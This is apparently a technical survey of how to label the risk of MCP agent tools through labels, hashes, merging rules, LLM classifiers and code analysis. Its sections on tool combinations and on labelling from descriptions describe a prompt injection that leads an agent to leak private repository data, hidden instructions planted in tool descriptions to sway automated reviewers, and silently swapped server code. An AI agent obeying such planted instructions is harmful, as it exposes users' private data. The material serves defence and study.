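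A shell runs any command the agent types, so its label must cover an unusually wide range of effects. In *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a coding agent listed its tools and sorted their effects into ten classes, from writing a file to reaching a person. The shell could produce five of the ten. Removing another dangerous tool from such an agent may therefore achieve little, because the shell can often do the same job. The only safe general label for a shell is the highest-risk one, and a host that wants to run it unattended needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the commands can reach.

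### The fields of a label

A label from someone other than the server author comes separately from the tool, so it must include enough information for a host to match it to the right tool.

| Field | What to record | Why the host needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Server identity | Package name and source, or remote address | Different servers can use the same display name |
| Tool name | The exact name in the tool list | One server may offer many tools |
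| Version | The release that the labeller examined | People can find the release and check the label |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the definition, and a list of the parts it covers | The host can detect a changed definition |
| Value | The finding in each dimension, any conditions on arguments, and the definitions used | "Destructive" varies in meaning |
| Labeller | The person or organisation responsible | The host can judge, correct or drop the source |
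| Date | The day of the examination | Old findings deserve less confidence |
| Kind of evidence | Name, description, author's statement, source code or test run | A guess should not pass for an inspection |

The specification requires tool names to be unique only within a server, and advises against using the server's own reported name to tell servers apart. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), a system for deciding when an approval should survive an update, identifies a server by combining its reported name with a fingerprint of the command that starts it. For a remote server, the address is the obvious identifier, but it can change. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that 4.2% of servers with several versions in the official registry had switched to a different host address, and that there was no mechanism to inform the clients already using them.

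A version number cannot replace the hash, because the registry does not keep versions of tool definitions. To compute the hash, the labeller writes the parts of the definition in a fixed order and runs them through a standard function such as SHA-256. The hash can reveal changes only in the parts it covers. The security scanner mcp-scan used to hash only the description, so it gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues widened a tool's arguments without changing its description. Such changes occur in practice. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an argument that selects which shell interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule written for commands in one shell no longer covered everything the tool could run.

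Hashing the whole definition catches such changes, but correcting a typo in the description also invalidates the label. Among the 39 servers that Ameur and colleagues examined, changes to titles or descriptions alone would have caused about two fifths of the renewed approvals under this policy.

The kind of evidence behind a label can matter as much as the finding. PolicyLayer's *file-manager* entry covers a tool with an empty description, which PolicyLayer labels destructive largely because tools with that name can usually delete files. It says the missing description lowers its confidence "significantly", but on the same page it also says that agents use the tool to remove resources permanently. A host that imported only the category could not tell this guess from a finding based on the code.

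### What a content hash cannot show

A hash of a tool's definition covers the text the server sends to describe the tool, but not the code that runs when the agent calls it. The operator of a remote server can replace that code at any time without changing the definition. *ETDI* (2025), an early proposal for stronger tool definitions, identifies this as the basic weakness that lets an approved tool become malicious. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, adds that an attacker may redirect the server's traffic or compromise another program the server depends on. Ameur and colleagues tested several approval rules against one such attack. It succeeded against all of them, including the strictest, which required a new approval after any change to the definition.

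Local servers allow a stronger check than remote ones. The labeller can hash the package file, which ties the label to particular code as long as the package's dependencies stay fixed and the package does not pass the work to a remote service. For a remote server, a matching hash confirms only that the published definition is the one the labeller examined, and the code behind it may have changed. The host can limit this risk by giving reassuring labels for remote tools an expiry date.

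### When nobody has looked

If a label database lists only warnings, the absence of a warning can mean either that the operator examined the tool and found nothing dangerous or that the operator never examined it. A host that treats a missing warning as a sign of safety will let unexamined tools run unattended.

MCP's defaults prevent this mistake, but once a host has filled in a missing `destructiveHint` with "true", an unexamined tool looks the same as one that somebody found to be destructive. The host should ask the user before the next call either way, but the difference matters when another label arrives. A new label that calls the tool non-destructive can reasonably fill a gap, but it should not cancel someone else's finding that the tool is destructive.

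Labels need separate values for "not examined" and "examined, no such effect found". A value for "examined, but undecided" is useful too. Doshi and colleagues include "unsure" among their proposed values and have it trigger a confirmation prompt. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, the reviewer declined to rate two tools from the payment company Stripe because there was too little evidence about how they worked. Another reviewer with the same documentation probably couldn't rate them either, whereas a tool that nobody has examined may take only a few minutes to rate.

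The specification lets a server offer different tools to users with different permissions. A labeller with an ordinary account could therefore examine every tool it sees and still miss one that only the customer's administrators can see. The database needs an entry for each tool the labeller has examined, because a single entry for the server does not show that anyone examined all of its tools.

### A rule for merging labels

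Before merging anything, whoever configures the host has to decide which labellers to accept, which may or may not include the server's author, and who has the authority to make exceptions. The values in each dimension also need an order, from least to most restrictive. For effects on data, the order is reads, changes, destroys. The host can then apply four steps to each dimension:

1. Collect the accepted labellers' labels for the tool's current hash. If there are none, or all of them are undecided, use the worst value.
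2. Otherwise, add any labels that the same labellers made for earlier hashes and have not replaced or withdrawn.
3. Use the most restrictive value in the combined set.
4. If the named authority has granted an exception for exactly this hash, act on the exception, but leave the labels as they are.

Let *C* be the set of current values, *S* the set of values from earlier hashes, and *w* the worst value in the dimension. Before any exception, the result is *w* if *C* is empty and max(*C* ∪ *S*) otherwise. An outdated label can therefore make the result stricter but can never be the reason a tool is allowed to run. If outdated labels were ignored, a server author could remove a database's warning by changing a comma in the description.

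Several existing systems use parts of this rule. Yan's software applies the strictest of the user's rules when several match, and asks the user when a label is missing or uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi require a documented reason for lowering a class, and let no one lower the class of a call that discloses information to outsiders. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the same principle to data. If an agent combines two documents, only people who could read both may read the result. None of these systems merges risk labels from several independent organisations, so they provide little evidence of how well the rule would work in that case.

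The main objection is that the result is always as strict as the strictest labeller. If the operator of one accepted database protects itself by marking every tool as destructive, the user gets a prompt for every call. Careful labellers can cause a milder version of this problem. If five labellers each wrongly warn about 5% of harmless tools, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of harmless tools will carry at least one warning.

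In Waghmare and Sufi's data, the reviewer (Sufi) rated 148 tools from the draft registry, giving 67 a stricter class than the registry did and six a more lenient one. By a rough calculation, the registry's labels would require approval for at most 85 of these tools, and taking the stricter label each time would raise that to at least 117. The sample deliberately included every tool in the two classes just above read-only, where disagreement may be more likely, and Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The increase for a typical set of tools could be much smaller.

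Treating missing labels as the worst case has a drawback too, because it adds prompts for harmless tools. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval step. They estimate that this would fall to 5.4% if every application asked before using any tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive. But among harmless tools that their software had flagged as suspicious, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Extra prompts protect users only if users read them. In Yan's experiment, participants in the group with standing rules let through 148 actions that went beyond the task, 133 of which they had personally approved.

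A majority vote would stop a single careless labeller from blocking everything, but it would also let two databases that had copied the author's annotation outvote the one labeller who had read the code. Giving priority to stronger evidence is more promising, but the host would then need to decide, for example, whether a test run that deleted nothing outranks a reading of the code that found a deletion. Being selective about labellers is simpler. A host can require evidence for each warning, accept a labeller only in the dimensions where it has proved reliable, and drop one whose warnings the authority repeatedly has to override.

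### One tool, three labellers

Suppose a company uses a project-management server from a well-known vendor. The company accepts labels from the vendor and one database, and its administrator can grant exceptions. The server has a tool named `archive_project`.

| Event | Result of merging | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor labels the tool non-destructive, for hash `a41f` | Changes | Runs it without asking |
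| The database labels it destructive, because the vendor deletes archived projects after 30 days | Destroys | Asks the user |
| The administrator permits it for hash `a41f`, because the company exports all projects every week | Destroys, with an exception | Runs it without asking |
| The vendor adds an argument, `purge_files`, and the hash becomes `c07e` | Destroys | Asks the user |

The vendor's and the database's labels are both right in a sense. Archiving a project deletes nothing immediately, but the system deletes the project a month later unless someone restores it. Only the administrator knows about the weekly exports, which make the deletion acceptable for this company.

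After the update, the vendor again labels the tool non-destructive, and the database has not yet examined the new version. The administrator's exception has lapsed because it applied only to `a41f`, but the database's earlier warning still applies. The user therefore gets a prompt until the administrator reviews the new argument. This is the right outcome because `purge_files` might delete attachments that the weekly export leaves out.

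The vendor could instead have shortened the 30 days to two without changing the definition. The hash would still be `a41f`, so the exception would remain in force, and a project could disappear between two exports. An expiry date on the exception would limit how long this lasted, but the host still could not detect the change.

### Tools that are dangerous only together

Correct labels on individual tools are not enough to determine how risky a session is. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent with separate tools for listing events, updating events and sending email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, giving the appointment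 as the reason. There is no attacker, and each tool does what its label would lead the user to expect.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Ntousakis analyses an attack on users of GitHub's MCP server in which the attacker posts a request in a public repository. The agent reads the request and follows hidden instructions in it to copy information from a private repository and publish it in the public one. Reading requests, reading files and updating files are all ordinary functions of the server.

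*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes the problem in terms of sets. Suppose a policy forbids combining the ability to read files with the ability to send data over a network. A tool that can only read files passes, and so does a tool that can only send data. An agent with both tools has the union of their capabilities, which the policy forbids. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves in general that two agents may reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof uses a deliberately small example, but it applies however carefully someone has checked each part.

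Most dangerous combinations probably arise when users connect several servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers and found that 370 had tools useful for stealing data, but only two had everything a complete attack would need. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested agents connected to several servers and found that data crossed a boundary in violation of policy at rates ranging from 11.5% to 41.3% across five models.

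A host can look for dangerous combinations of tools before a session starts. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes software that maps the possible sequences of tool calls, using each tool's level of trust, the sensitivity of its data and its ability to send data out. The map helps someone choose which servers to connect, but it is less useful for judging a particular call, because an assistant with access to email, files and the web always has a dangerous combination available.

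For that decision, the host can track what has already happened in the session. In Microsoft's prototype, data from a private repository is labeled "private" and a request from a public repository is labeled "untrusted". An agent that has read both cannot post publicly, but one that has worked only with public repositories can. Similarly, in *ChainCaps* (2026), data can lose permissions as it passes from tool to tool but can never regain them.

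Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler guard that uses their tool labels. Once a session has read any data, the guard gives the highest risk class to every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether a tool reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904 prompts instead of 1,895. All 11 additional catches depended on labelling web retrieval as a way to send data out as well as read it, since an agent can put private information into the address it requests.

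## Labelling tools from their names and descriptions

Somebody has to label the tools before a host can merge labels or check for dangerous combinations. The easiest method is to have a language model read what each server already publishes about its tools. This text is almost always available. Of the 2,766 tools on the local servers that Afsar managed to start, 2,759 had a description, and all 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined had a name, a description and an input schema. Most tools in both samples had no annotations, but a labeller can still cover many of them by working from their descriptions.

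### The procedure

The work has five steps:

1. Define each label value, and settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether overwriting a note counts as destroying it.
2. Send each server a `tools/list` request and save every tool's name, description and input schema.
3. Give the model the definitions and one tool at a time, and ask for labels in a fixed format with a confidence score.
4. Store each label with a content hash of the text behind it, and record that the evidence was a description.
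5. Give a person the tools on which the model was unsure or returned an invalid answer, and treat those tools as dangerous until that person decides.

The model should not see the author's annotations in step 3, because it might copy them. The labeller can then compare its labels with the annotations and look into any tool whose description and annotations conflict. The hash in step 4 is needed because authors revise their servers. *Same Name, Different Server* found that half of the servers with several versions had changed what they advertise.

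Kellogg (2025), in *MCP Colors*, describes labelling about 200 tools for work by putting them in a spreadsheet and having a language model fill in the labels. This let Kellogg concentrate on writing precise criteria, which would also apply to tools added later. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *MCP Colors*, defines the two labels. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it performs a critical action that nobody would want an attacker to trigger. An agent may have red tools or blue tools, but not both. The scheme is a version of Willison's "lethal trifecta" without the private-data label, because Kellogg's agents always handle private data.

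One of Kellogg's examples of a blue tool sends email to the chief executive. The wrong message could be very embarrassing, even though it would destroy nothing and reveal only information the chief executive is allowed to see. A server author could not know which recipients matter to a particular company. An outside labeller can therefore add a judgement about what counts as critical, even when all the evidence comes from the author. Kellogg reports no check of the labels, so the example shows that one person can do the job but not how well the model did it.

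### How closely a model agrees with people

Yan's experiment comparing standing rules with case-by-case approval used labels fixed in advance. Yan also built a classifier that could assign such labels automatically, and tested it separately. The classifier runs inside a simple gateway, which labels each tool when the server lists it and applies the user's rules when the agent calls it. It uses Claude Sonnet 5, which reads the tool's name, description and input schema. The model assigns one or more of ten action types (including reading, deleting, sending and spending), records any sensitive data the tool handles, and marks whether the tool's effects reach beyond the user's own environment.

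For comparison, three people independently labelled 120 tools, selected from a collection of 538 to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. They agreed closely on action types, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, then ran the classifier on the other 100 without further changes to the instructions.

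The model chose exactly the same set of action types as the people for 69.0% of these unseen tools. Ignoring missing or extra secondary actions, it agreed with them on the main action for 90.0%. Agreement was 77.8% on sensitive data and 86.9% on whether the effects reached outside. With only 100 tools, the sampling error on the 69.0% figure is about nine percentage points either way.

For 21 of the 100 tools, the model got the main action right and some other action wrong. Such errors can be harmless or serious. Suppose people label a file tool as modifying and deleting, but the model labels it only as modifying. If modifying is the main action, the looser measure counts this as agreement, but a rule against deletion would fail to block the tool.

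Yan also tried three simpler methods on all 120 tools:

| Method | How it labels a tool | Exact agreement | Main-action agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the name, description and schema with the definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords | Looks for set action words in the name and description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Permission scope | Sorts the tool into read, write or admin, then assigns the actions that go with that level | 16.7% | 75.8% |
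| Nearest neighbour | Copies the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The model's exact score is higher here than on the unseen tools because the table includes the 20 tools used to refine the instructions. By subtraction, the model matched the people exactly on 18 of those 20. Testing a classifier on the tools used to tune it is likely to overstate its accuracy on new tools.

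Keyword matching identifies a tool's main action fairly well and takes almost no computation, but it can also fail badly. Yao and colleagues used software that looked for verbs such as "delete" and "send" in tool names, along with destructive hints, descriptions of permanent effects and confirmation steps in the code. In 40 repositories that they checked in full, the software had found 188 tools that were destructive but flagged only 54 of them as destructive. Their standard was stricter than Yan's because they judged tools from the source code, and some of the missed effects may not have appeared in the names or descriptions.

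Unlike a keyword list, the language model can label the same text differently from one run to the next. Yan picked ten difficult tools and ten clear ones and classified each ten times. The clear tools received the same labels every time. Among the difficult ones, the action label varied for five tools, the label for whether effects reached outside varied for five, and the sensitive-data label varied for four. Storing the first answer keeps a host's behaviour consistent, but it makes a partly random choice permanent for these tools.

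### What the error rates mean for 1,000 tools

Agreement scores do not show whether a wrong label is too lenient or too cautious. Yan measured the two errors separately by simulating a user who had forbidden one type of action, and repeating this for each type. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden type and blocked 4% of the other tools.

Yan then required user approval for any tool the model labelled with a confidence score below 0.6. The share of forbidden tools that could run without review fell from 14% to 11%, while the share of permitted tools stopped or sent for approval rose from 4% to 7%.

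The effect on a real collection depends on how many of its tools are dangerous. In the 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues checked in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive in their broad sense, which also covers sending messages. At that rate, 1,000 tools would include 210 destructive ones, and Yan's error rates would give roughly these results:

| | Classifier alone | With the confidence threshold |
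|---|---|---|
| Destructive tools that could run without review, out of 210 | 29 | 23 |
| Other tools stopped or sent for approval, out of 790 | 32 | 55 |

Without the threshold, the classifier would clear 787 tools to run unattended, and 29 of them, nearly 4%, would be destructive. That is far better than clearing every tool, but one of the 29 might delete a customer's records. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

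These counts are only a rough guide. Yan deliberately included hard tools, so the error rates for an ordinary collection could be lower. The rates are also averages over ten types of action, and the classifier may do better or worse on specific types such as deletion or payments. They could also understate the errors, because Yan's annotators judged each tool by its published text, so a tool that deletes data without mentioning it would not count as an error.

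The threshold helps so little because the model's confidence scores are rarely low. Only 3 of the 120 tools scored below 0.6. For every additional destructive tool it catches, the threshold sends about four harmless ones to a person for approval. A higher threshold would catch more mistakes but also send more tools for approval, and no threshold would catch a mistake the model makes with full confidence.

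Repeated runs might be a better way to find doubtful cases. In Yan's test, the tools whose labels changed between runs were all among those selected as difficult, and some of them had confidence scores above the threshold. A labeller could classify each tool several times and pass any whose labels vary to a person. Nobody has tested how many errors this would catch, and it would miss any tool the model mislabels the same way every time.

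### Higher agreement on easier tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. The labels were for an access-control system that stops agents from taking dangerous actions under an attacker's influence. OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators independently labelled 80 tools from InjecAgent, a benchmark for attacks on agents. They gave each tool a value for five attributes: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output contains personal information, and whether that output is trustworthy. The overall Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two labellers, was 0.95.

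Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *p* is the share of items on which two labellers agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). On sensitivity, the attribute closest to a risk rating, the published labels agree for about 92% of tools. But both sides rated most tools "high", so two labellers who assigned ratings at random in the same proportions would agree about 67% of the time. Kappa for sensitivity is therefore 0.77.

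The five attributes have an average kappa of 0.89, lower than the overall 0.95. The overall figure is higher because it pools the answers to five separate questions. Answers to different questions can never match, so pooling lowers the rate of agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa for the same rate of actual agreement. A buyer comparing labellers should ask for the kappa on the label the host will use.

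The model and the annotators disagreed about the sensitivity of six tools, and the model rated five of them as more sensitive than the annotators did. The exception was `WebBrowserNavigateTo`, which opens a web page. The annotators classed it as executing an action and rated it moderately sensitive because an attacker could use it for phishing. The model classed it as reading and rated its sensitivity low. Once the agent has taken in untrusted outside content, one of the system's rules blocks tools that write or execute and are at least moderately sensitive. This rule would not have applied to the browser tool with the model's labels. Ji and colleagues used the human labels wherever the two differed, so their finding that the system stopped every attack in the benchmarks applies to labels that people had already corrected.

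The benchmark was also easier than Yan's test set. Names such as `GitHubDeleteRepository` and `VenmoWithdrawMoney` make it fairly clear what the tools do, and the model received a specification of each tool's output, which many MCP servers do not provide. Ji and colleagues decided that labelling was not feasible for another benchmark, whose tools had only functional descriptions and no details of their targets or data sources.

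### Labels for statistics and labels for decisions

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the largest effort to label tools from their names and descriptions, though it did so to examine what agents can do in general and how that is changing, rather than to set risk labels. The study collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into three classes. Perception tools read data (50.6% of the total), reasoning tools analyse it (13.4%), and action tools change something outside the agent (36.0%).

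Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of 100 items, choosing a class for each item without seeing the model's answer. Earlier research on AI use had shown people the model's answer and asked whether it was acceptable, which encourages them to approve anything plausible. The validators agreed with the model on 81% of tools, with a kappa of 0.7. A labeller who has people review a model's labels could have them classify a random sample blind, even if reviewing everything that way would take too long.

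If the same rate of disagreement held for the whole collection, a human reader would have classified about 34,000 tools differently. Stein's statistics could still be accurate, because action tools that the model classified as perception tools may roughly balance mistakes in the other direction. A host's errors do not cancel out in this way, because labelling one tool too strictly does not make up for letting another, mislabelled tool delete a user's notes.

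Agreement was lower, at 72% with a kappa of 0.3, on whether a server gives access to an open-ended environment such as the web or a whole computer. Tools that give such access are the ones whose risk depends most on how the agent uses them, so a labeller should probably review them individually. Stein's classes also don't translate directly into risk labels, because an action tool might either save a draft or transfer money. Stein suggests that future classifications should distinguish actions by how reversible and consequential they are.

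### The author's account, read by someone else

The main objection to all these methods is that the server's author wrote the text the model reads. Someone else now assigns the label, but it is still based on what the author says about the tool. If an author describes `list_notes` as returning the user's notes but its code deletes them, a good classifier and three careful annotators will all label it read-only, which would count as perfect agreement in Yan's test.

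The annotators in Yan's study and in Ji and colleagues' study worked from the same descriptions as the model, and none of the studies ran the tools to check the labels. The agreement figures therefore measure how well a model reads the descriptions, but they don't show whether those descriptions are true.

Even so, a description can be good evidence against its author's safety claims, because a host can safely accept a warning from anyone. Suppose the notes server's author described both tools honestly but copied `readOnlyHint: true` onto each. The description of `delete_note` is still "Delete a note permanently", so the classifier labels the tool destructive, and a host that follows the stricter label asks the user. Trofimov and Novikov found that many servers use a single combination of hints for most of their tools, which makes such carelessness plausible. Nobody has counted how often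 it produces a false label.

Missing annotations are a more awkward case, because under MCP's defaults only a reassuring label changes what the host does. If `list_notes` is described as only returning notes, the classifier can label it read-only, and the host no longer has to ask the user before every call. But the host would then be relying on a statement by an unknown author, who is no more trustworthy because a model has restated it. The rule about untrusted servers forbids relying on such a statement when it comes as an annotation.

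One reason to trust a description somewhat more than an annotation is that the agent uses descriptions to choose tools, so a wrong description will soon stop the server from working properly. A wrong annotation may never cause a visible fault. Honest authors therefore have an incentive to describe a tool's main function correctly, but no such incentive to mention its side effects. The need for a working server also does little to restrain a dishonest author, whose tool can work as described and also copy the user's notes to another server.

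Omissions are probably more common than lies in tool descriptions. Shi and colleagues found that most descriptions covered only a tool's basic function. The description of `archive_project` might be just "Archive a project", even though the project is deleted 30 days later. A model given only this description might infer that something is missing, but it can't determine what.

AI assistants may have written many of these descriptions. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the servers created in February 2026, and Claude Code was the most common assistant. A model may therefore be labelling a tool from text that a closely related model wrote. If the coding assistant missed a side effect, the classifier is unlikely to detect it from the assistant's description.

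An author can deceive the classifier by leaving the dangerous behaviour out of the text, in which case no improvement in the model's reading will help. An author can also put instructions for the classifier in the description, such as a sentence telling automated reviewers to rate the tool read-only. A labeller can make such instructions less effective by telling the model to treat the description purely as data, and by flagging any text that appears to address a reviewer. Yan names both risks but tested only ordinary tools, so the 14% miss rate does not apply to tools whose authors are trying to deceive the classifier.

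Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that tools come from a trusted software kit. That assumption is reasonable for a company labelling its own tools or those of a vendor it already relies on, and a classifier can save such a company a lot of work. For tools by unknown authors, a host can act on the classifier's warnings immediately, but it should not rely on low-risk labels until someone has read the code or watched the tool run.

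## Labelling tools from code and observed behaviour

A tool does what its code makes it do, whatever the server's author writes in its description. In *static analysis*, a labeller searches that code with fixed rules or has a language model read it, without running it. In *dynamic analysis*, the labeller runs the tool in a sandbox and records which files, programs and network addresses it uses.

A malicious map server shows how the methods differ. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of its code, which contains the address of Google's map service. When an agent asks for details of a place, the code assembles a different address from a list of character codes and contacts that instead. A rule that searches for suspicious addresses would find only Google's. A language model would probably detect that the function replaces the address. A sandbox would record the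 connection to the unknown machine, but only if the test called this tool.

### Searching code with rules

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which uses both rules and test runs. The rules match patterns in Python code and tool descriptions, such as `subprocess.run`, which starts another program. Each match counts as evidence of a capability, such as writing files or running commands. Scanning a small test server took less than two seconds.

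Of nine deliberately vulnerable servers, two were written in Python and seven in JavaScript. The rules found risky capabilities in both Python servers, but the JavaScript servers all scored zero because the software cannot yet analyse that language. If a label database imported these scores without a check on which languages the scanner supports, it would list seven vulnerable servers as harmless.

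Huang and colleagues also tested the rules on 491 tool descriptions containing hidden malicious instructions. The rules matched 367 of them (74.7%), but 92.3% of the resulting risk ratings were "low". The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but only for samples with the signs that the rules search for.

Rules can also fail earlier, because they first have to find the tools. The rule-based extractor that Yao and colleagues used to flag destructive tools missed 83% of them in the 40 repositories checked in full. The extractor found some of these tools but did not flag them, and rules that searched the code itself for deletions might recover some of those. It did not find 131 of the destructive tools, often because the server registered its tools through another framework or generated them from a table.

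*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains why tools are hard to find in a server's code. C programs start at a function called `main`, and Android apps have standard entry points, but an MCP server may connect a tool's name to the code behind it only when a call arrives. If the server runs, a labeller can at least detect missing tools by comparing the tools extracted from the code with the server's own tool list.

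Rules are more dependable for narrow questions about the text of the code. One check in the scanner from *Same Name, Different Server* looks for dependencies without a fixed version. One person reviewed 42 of these findings and judged 39 correct (93%). A labeller can use this check to decide whether a package's hash is reliable.

### Having a language model read the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to test whether tool descriptions are true. Its software, DCIChecker, collects the function behind each tool, the functions it calls (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares this code with the description. The study covered 19,200 tools on Python servers. Of the 17,030 that had both a description and usable code, 1,907 (11.2%) had descriptions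 that did not match their code.

Many of the mismatches would not mislead a host about risk. The most common kind, at 35.4% of mismatches, is a description that includes something the code cannot do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data to an outside address, make up 24.8% of mismatches, or just under 3% of the tools checked. Other mismatches can also hide a risk, so the share of descriptions that do so may be higher.

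The wording of the question made a large difference. Shi, Zhang and colleagues had people check 400 of the tools. When asked whether description and code were consistent, the model found only 47% of the mismatches that people had confirmed. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all the confirmed mismatches, but about a fifth of its reports were wrong. DCIChecker prompts the model with both questions and has it settle any conflict between its answers. This method found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 96% of its reports were correct.

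The 97.5% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because DCIChecker had already flagged half of the 400 tools. People found five mismatches among the 200 tools it had passed as consistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 mismatches in the full collection and found roughly 83% of them all, although five errors are too few for a precise estimate.

Yao and colleagues used models to label tools directly, with a procedure that other labellers could copy:

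1. Fix each repository at one version, so that everyone reads the same code.
2. Write a guide that defines every label and gives examples in code.
3. Give two models from different companies the guide, the code for the tool and read access to the rest of the repository, without showing either model the other's labels.
4. Have a third model reread the code and settle disagreements.
5. Have people label a sample without seeing the models' answers.

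The two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, labelled 366 tools, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled disputes. Besides deciding whether a tool was destructive, they assigned it a *confirmation tier*, which describes what the server does before it acts. For `delete_note`, the tiers would be:

| Tier | What happens before the note disappears |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and no annotation marks the tool as destructive |
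| T1 | Nothing, but an annotation marks the tool as destructive |
| T2 | The server requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as `confirm=true` |
| T3 | The server asks the user through the host, but goes ahead if the host cannot pass on the question |
| T4 | The server refuses unless a person has approved |

The two models assigned the same tier to 95% of tools. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools, and their tier matched the models' final label for 58. Yao and colleagues also tested the models on 20 tools whose confirmation code or annotations they had edited, so they knew the correct labels. Some of the edits moved the decisive step into another function. Both models labelled all 20 tools correctly.

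Agreement was lower on whether a tool is destructive, which also requires judging what is hard to undo. In all the errors that people found there, the models had labelled a harmless tool destructive. But the models had labelled only 12 of the 60 tools harmless, too few to show that they rarely label a destructive tool harmless.

Reading the code also gives an estimate of how often server authors' labels are wrong. The figures in Yao and colleagues imply that about 5% of the destructive tools the extractor flagged have a read-only or non-destructive annotation and no confirmation step. Including the tools it missed raises the estimate to at least 10%. Some of these annotations may be correct under MCP's narrower definition of "destructive".

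Bühler and colleagues had models label whole servers. For each of 296 popular servers, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and drafted five lists of the permissions the server needed, such as reading files, running commands or using the network. GPT-5 then merged the drafts.

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 answers. The researchers sent lists to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 never replied. Seventeen accepted the list and four rejected it, which gives the 80.9%. Another four were still discussing it and were not counted. One developer who objected pointed out that the server used only online services and did not need to read local files.

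Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers. The generated lists matched theirs on 96.5% of individual permissions, but only 28 of the 48 lists were identical. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the model had left out a permission that the researchers had included. Used as a label, a list with such an omission would make the server look safer than it is. AgentBound limits the harm by running each server in a container that blocks anything not on its list, so an omission is more likely to break a tool than to expose the user's data.

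Permission lists are too coarse to replace labels on tools. Suppose `list_notes` and `delete_note` both contact the same online service. Their server needs only network access, so its permission list would have one entry and would not show that `delete_note` destroys data. About 83% of the generated lists included network access.

### Watching a tool run

A test run reveals what a tool does regardless of the programming language it is written in. mcp-sec-audit starts the server in a container, sends its tools test inputs (including malicious ones) and monitors the operating system for file access, network connections and new programs. It flagged all nine vulnerable servers, including the seven that its rules could not analyse.

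That result is weaker than it looks, because five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a deceptive name. The score may therefore reflect what any JavaScript server does when it starts. Testing harmless servers would have shown whether it does, but Huang and colleagues tested none.

Planted markers provide clearer evidence. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) puts recognisable text in files, settings and tool inputs, then checks whether it appears in what the tool returns to the model. If it does, the labeller knows the tool can expose that data.

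*Parasites in the Toolchain*, a much larger study, also used markers where possible. A language model first read the descriptions of 12,230 tools and picked out those that might bring in outside content, read private data or send data out. Three people reviewed its answers, which left 5,666 suspected tools. The researchers then had an agent in Cursor, a code editor, call these tools, and confirmed a risky capability in 1,062 of them.

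The other 4,604 tools are not necessarily safe. About 30% of the servers needed hard-to-obtain accounts with outside services, some depended on databases or other software, and several did not run reliably. The study also reports that the model, working from descriptions, found 98% of the tools that reviewers considered risky. But the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning when they judged the tools.

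A test run can show that a tool is dangerous but not that it is safe. If `list_notes` deletes a file during a test, the labeller knows it can delete files. If it deletes nothing, it may still delete files with an argument, account or date that the test did not include. The vendor deletes a project 30 days after `archive_project` archives it, and a test would normally end long before then. When a deletion appears in the code but not in a test run, the host should normally go by the code.

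Some of the most convincing results come from using the code to decide what to test. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) checks the code to see whether an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, then runs the server to confirm whether it does. It raised no false alarms on servers without known vulnerabilities of the kinds its rules cover, but it missed other kinds, such as SQL injection.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) also considers whether a tool's access fits its purpose. Its software infers a policy for each tool, for example that a tool for comparing versions of files should stay inside the project's folder. The software then runs the tool in a contained environment to see whether the tool will return a fake credential. This evidence is particularly useful for a label because it connects a line of code, an observed effect and the reason that effect is a problem.

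### How reliable existing scanners are

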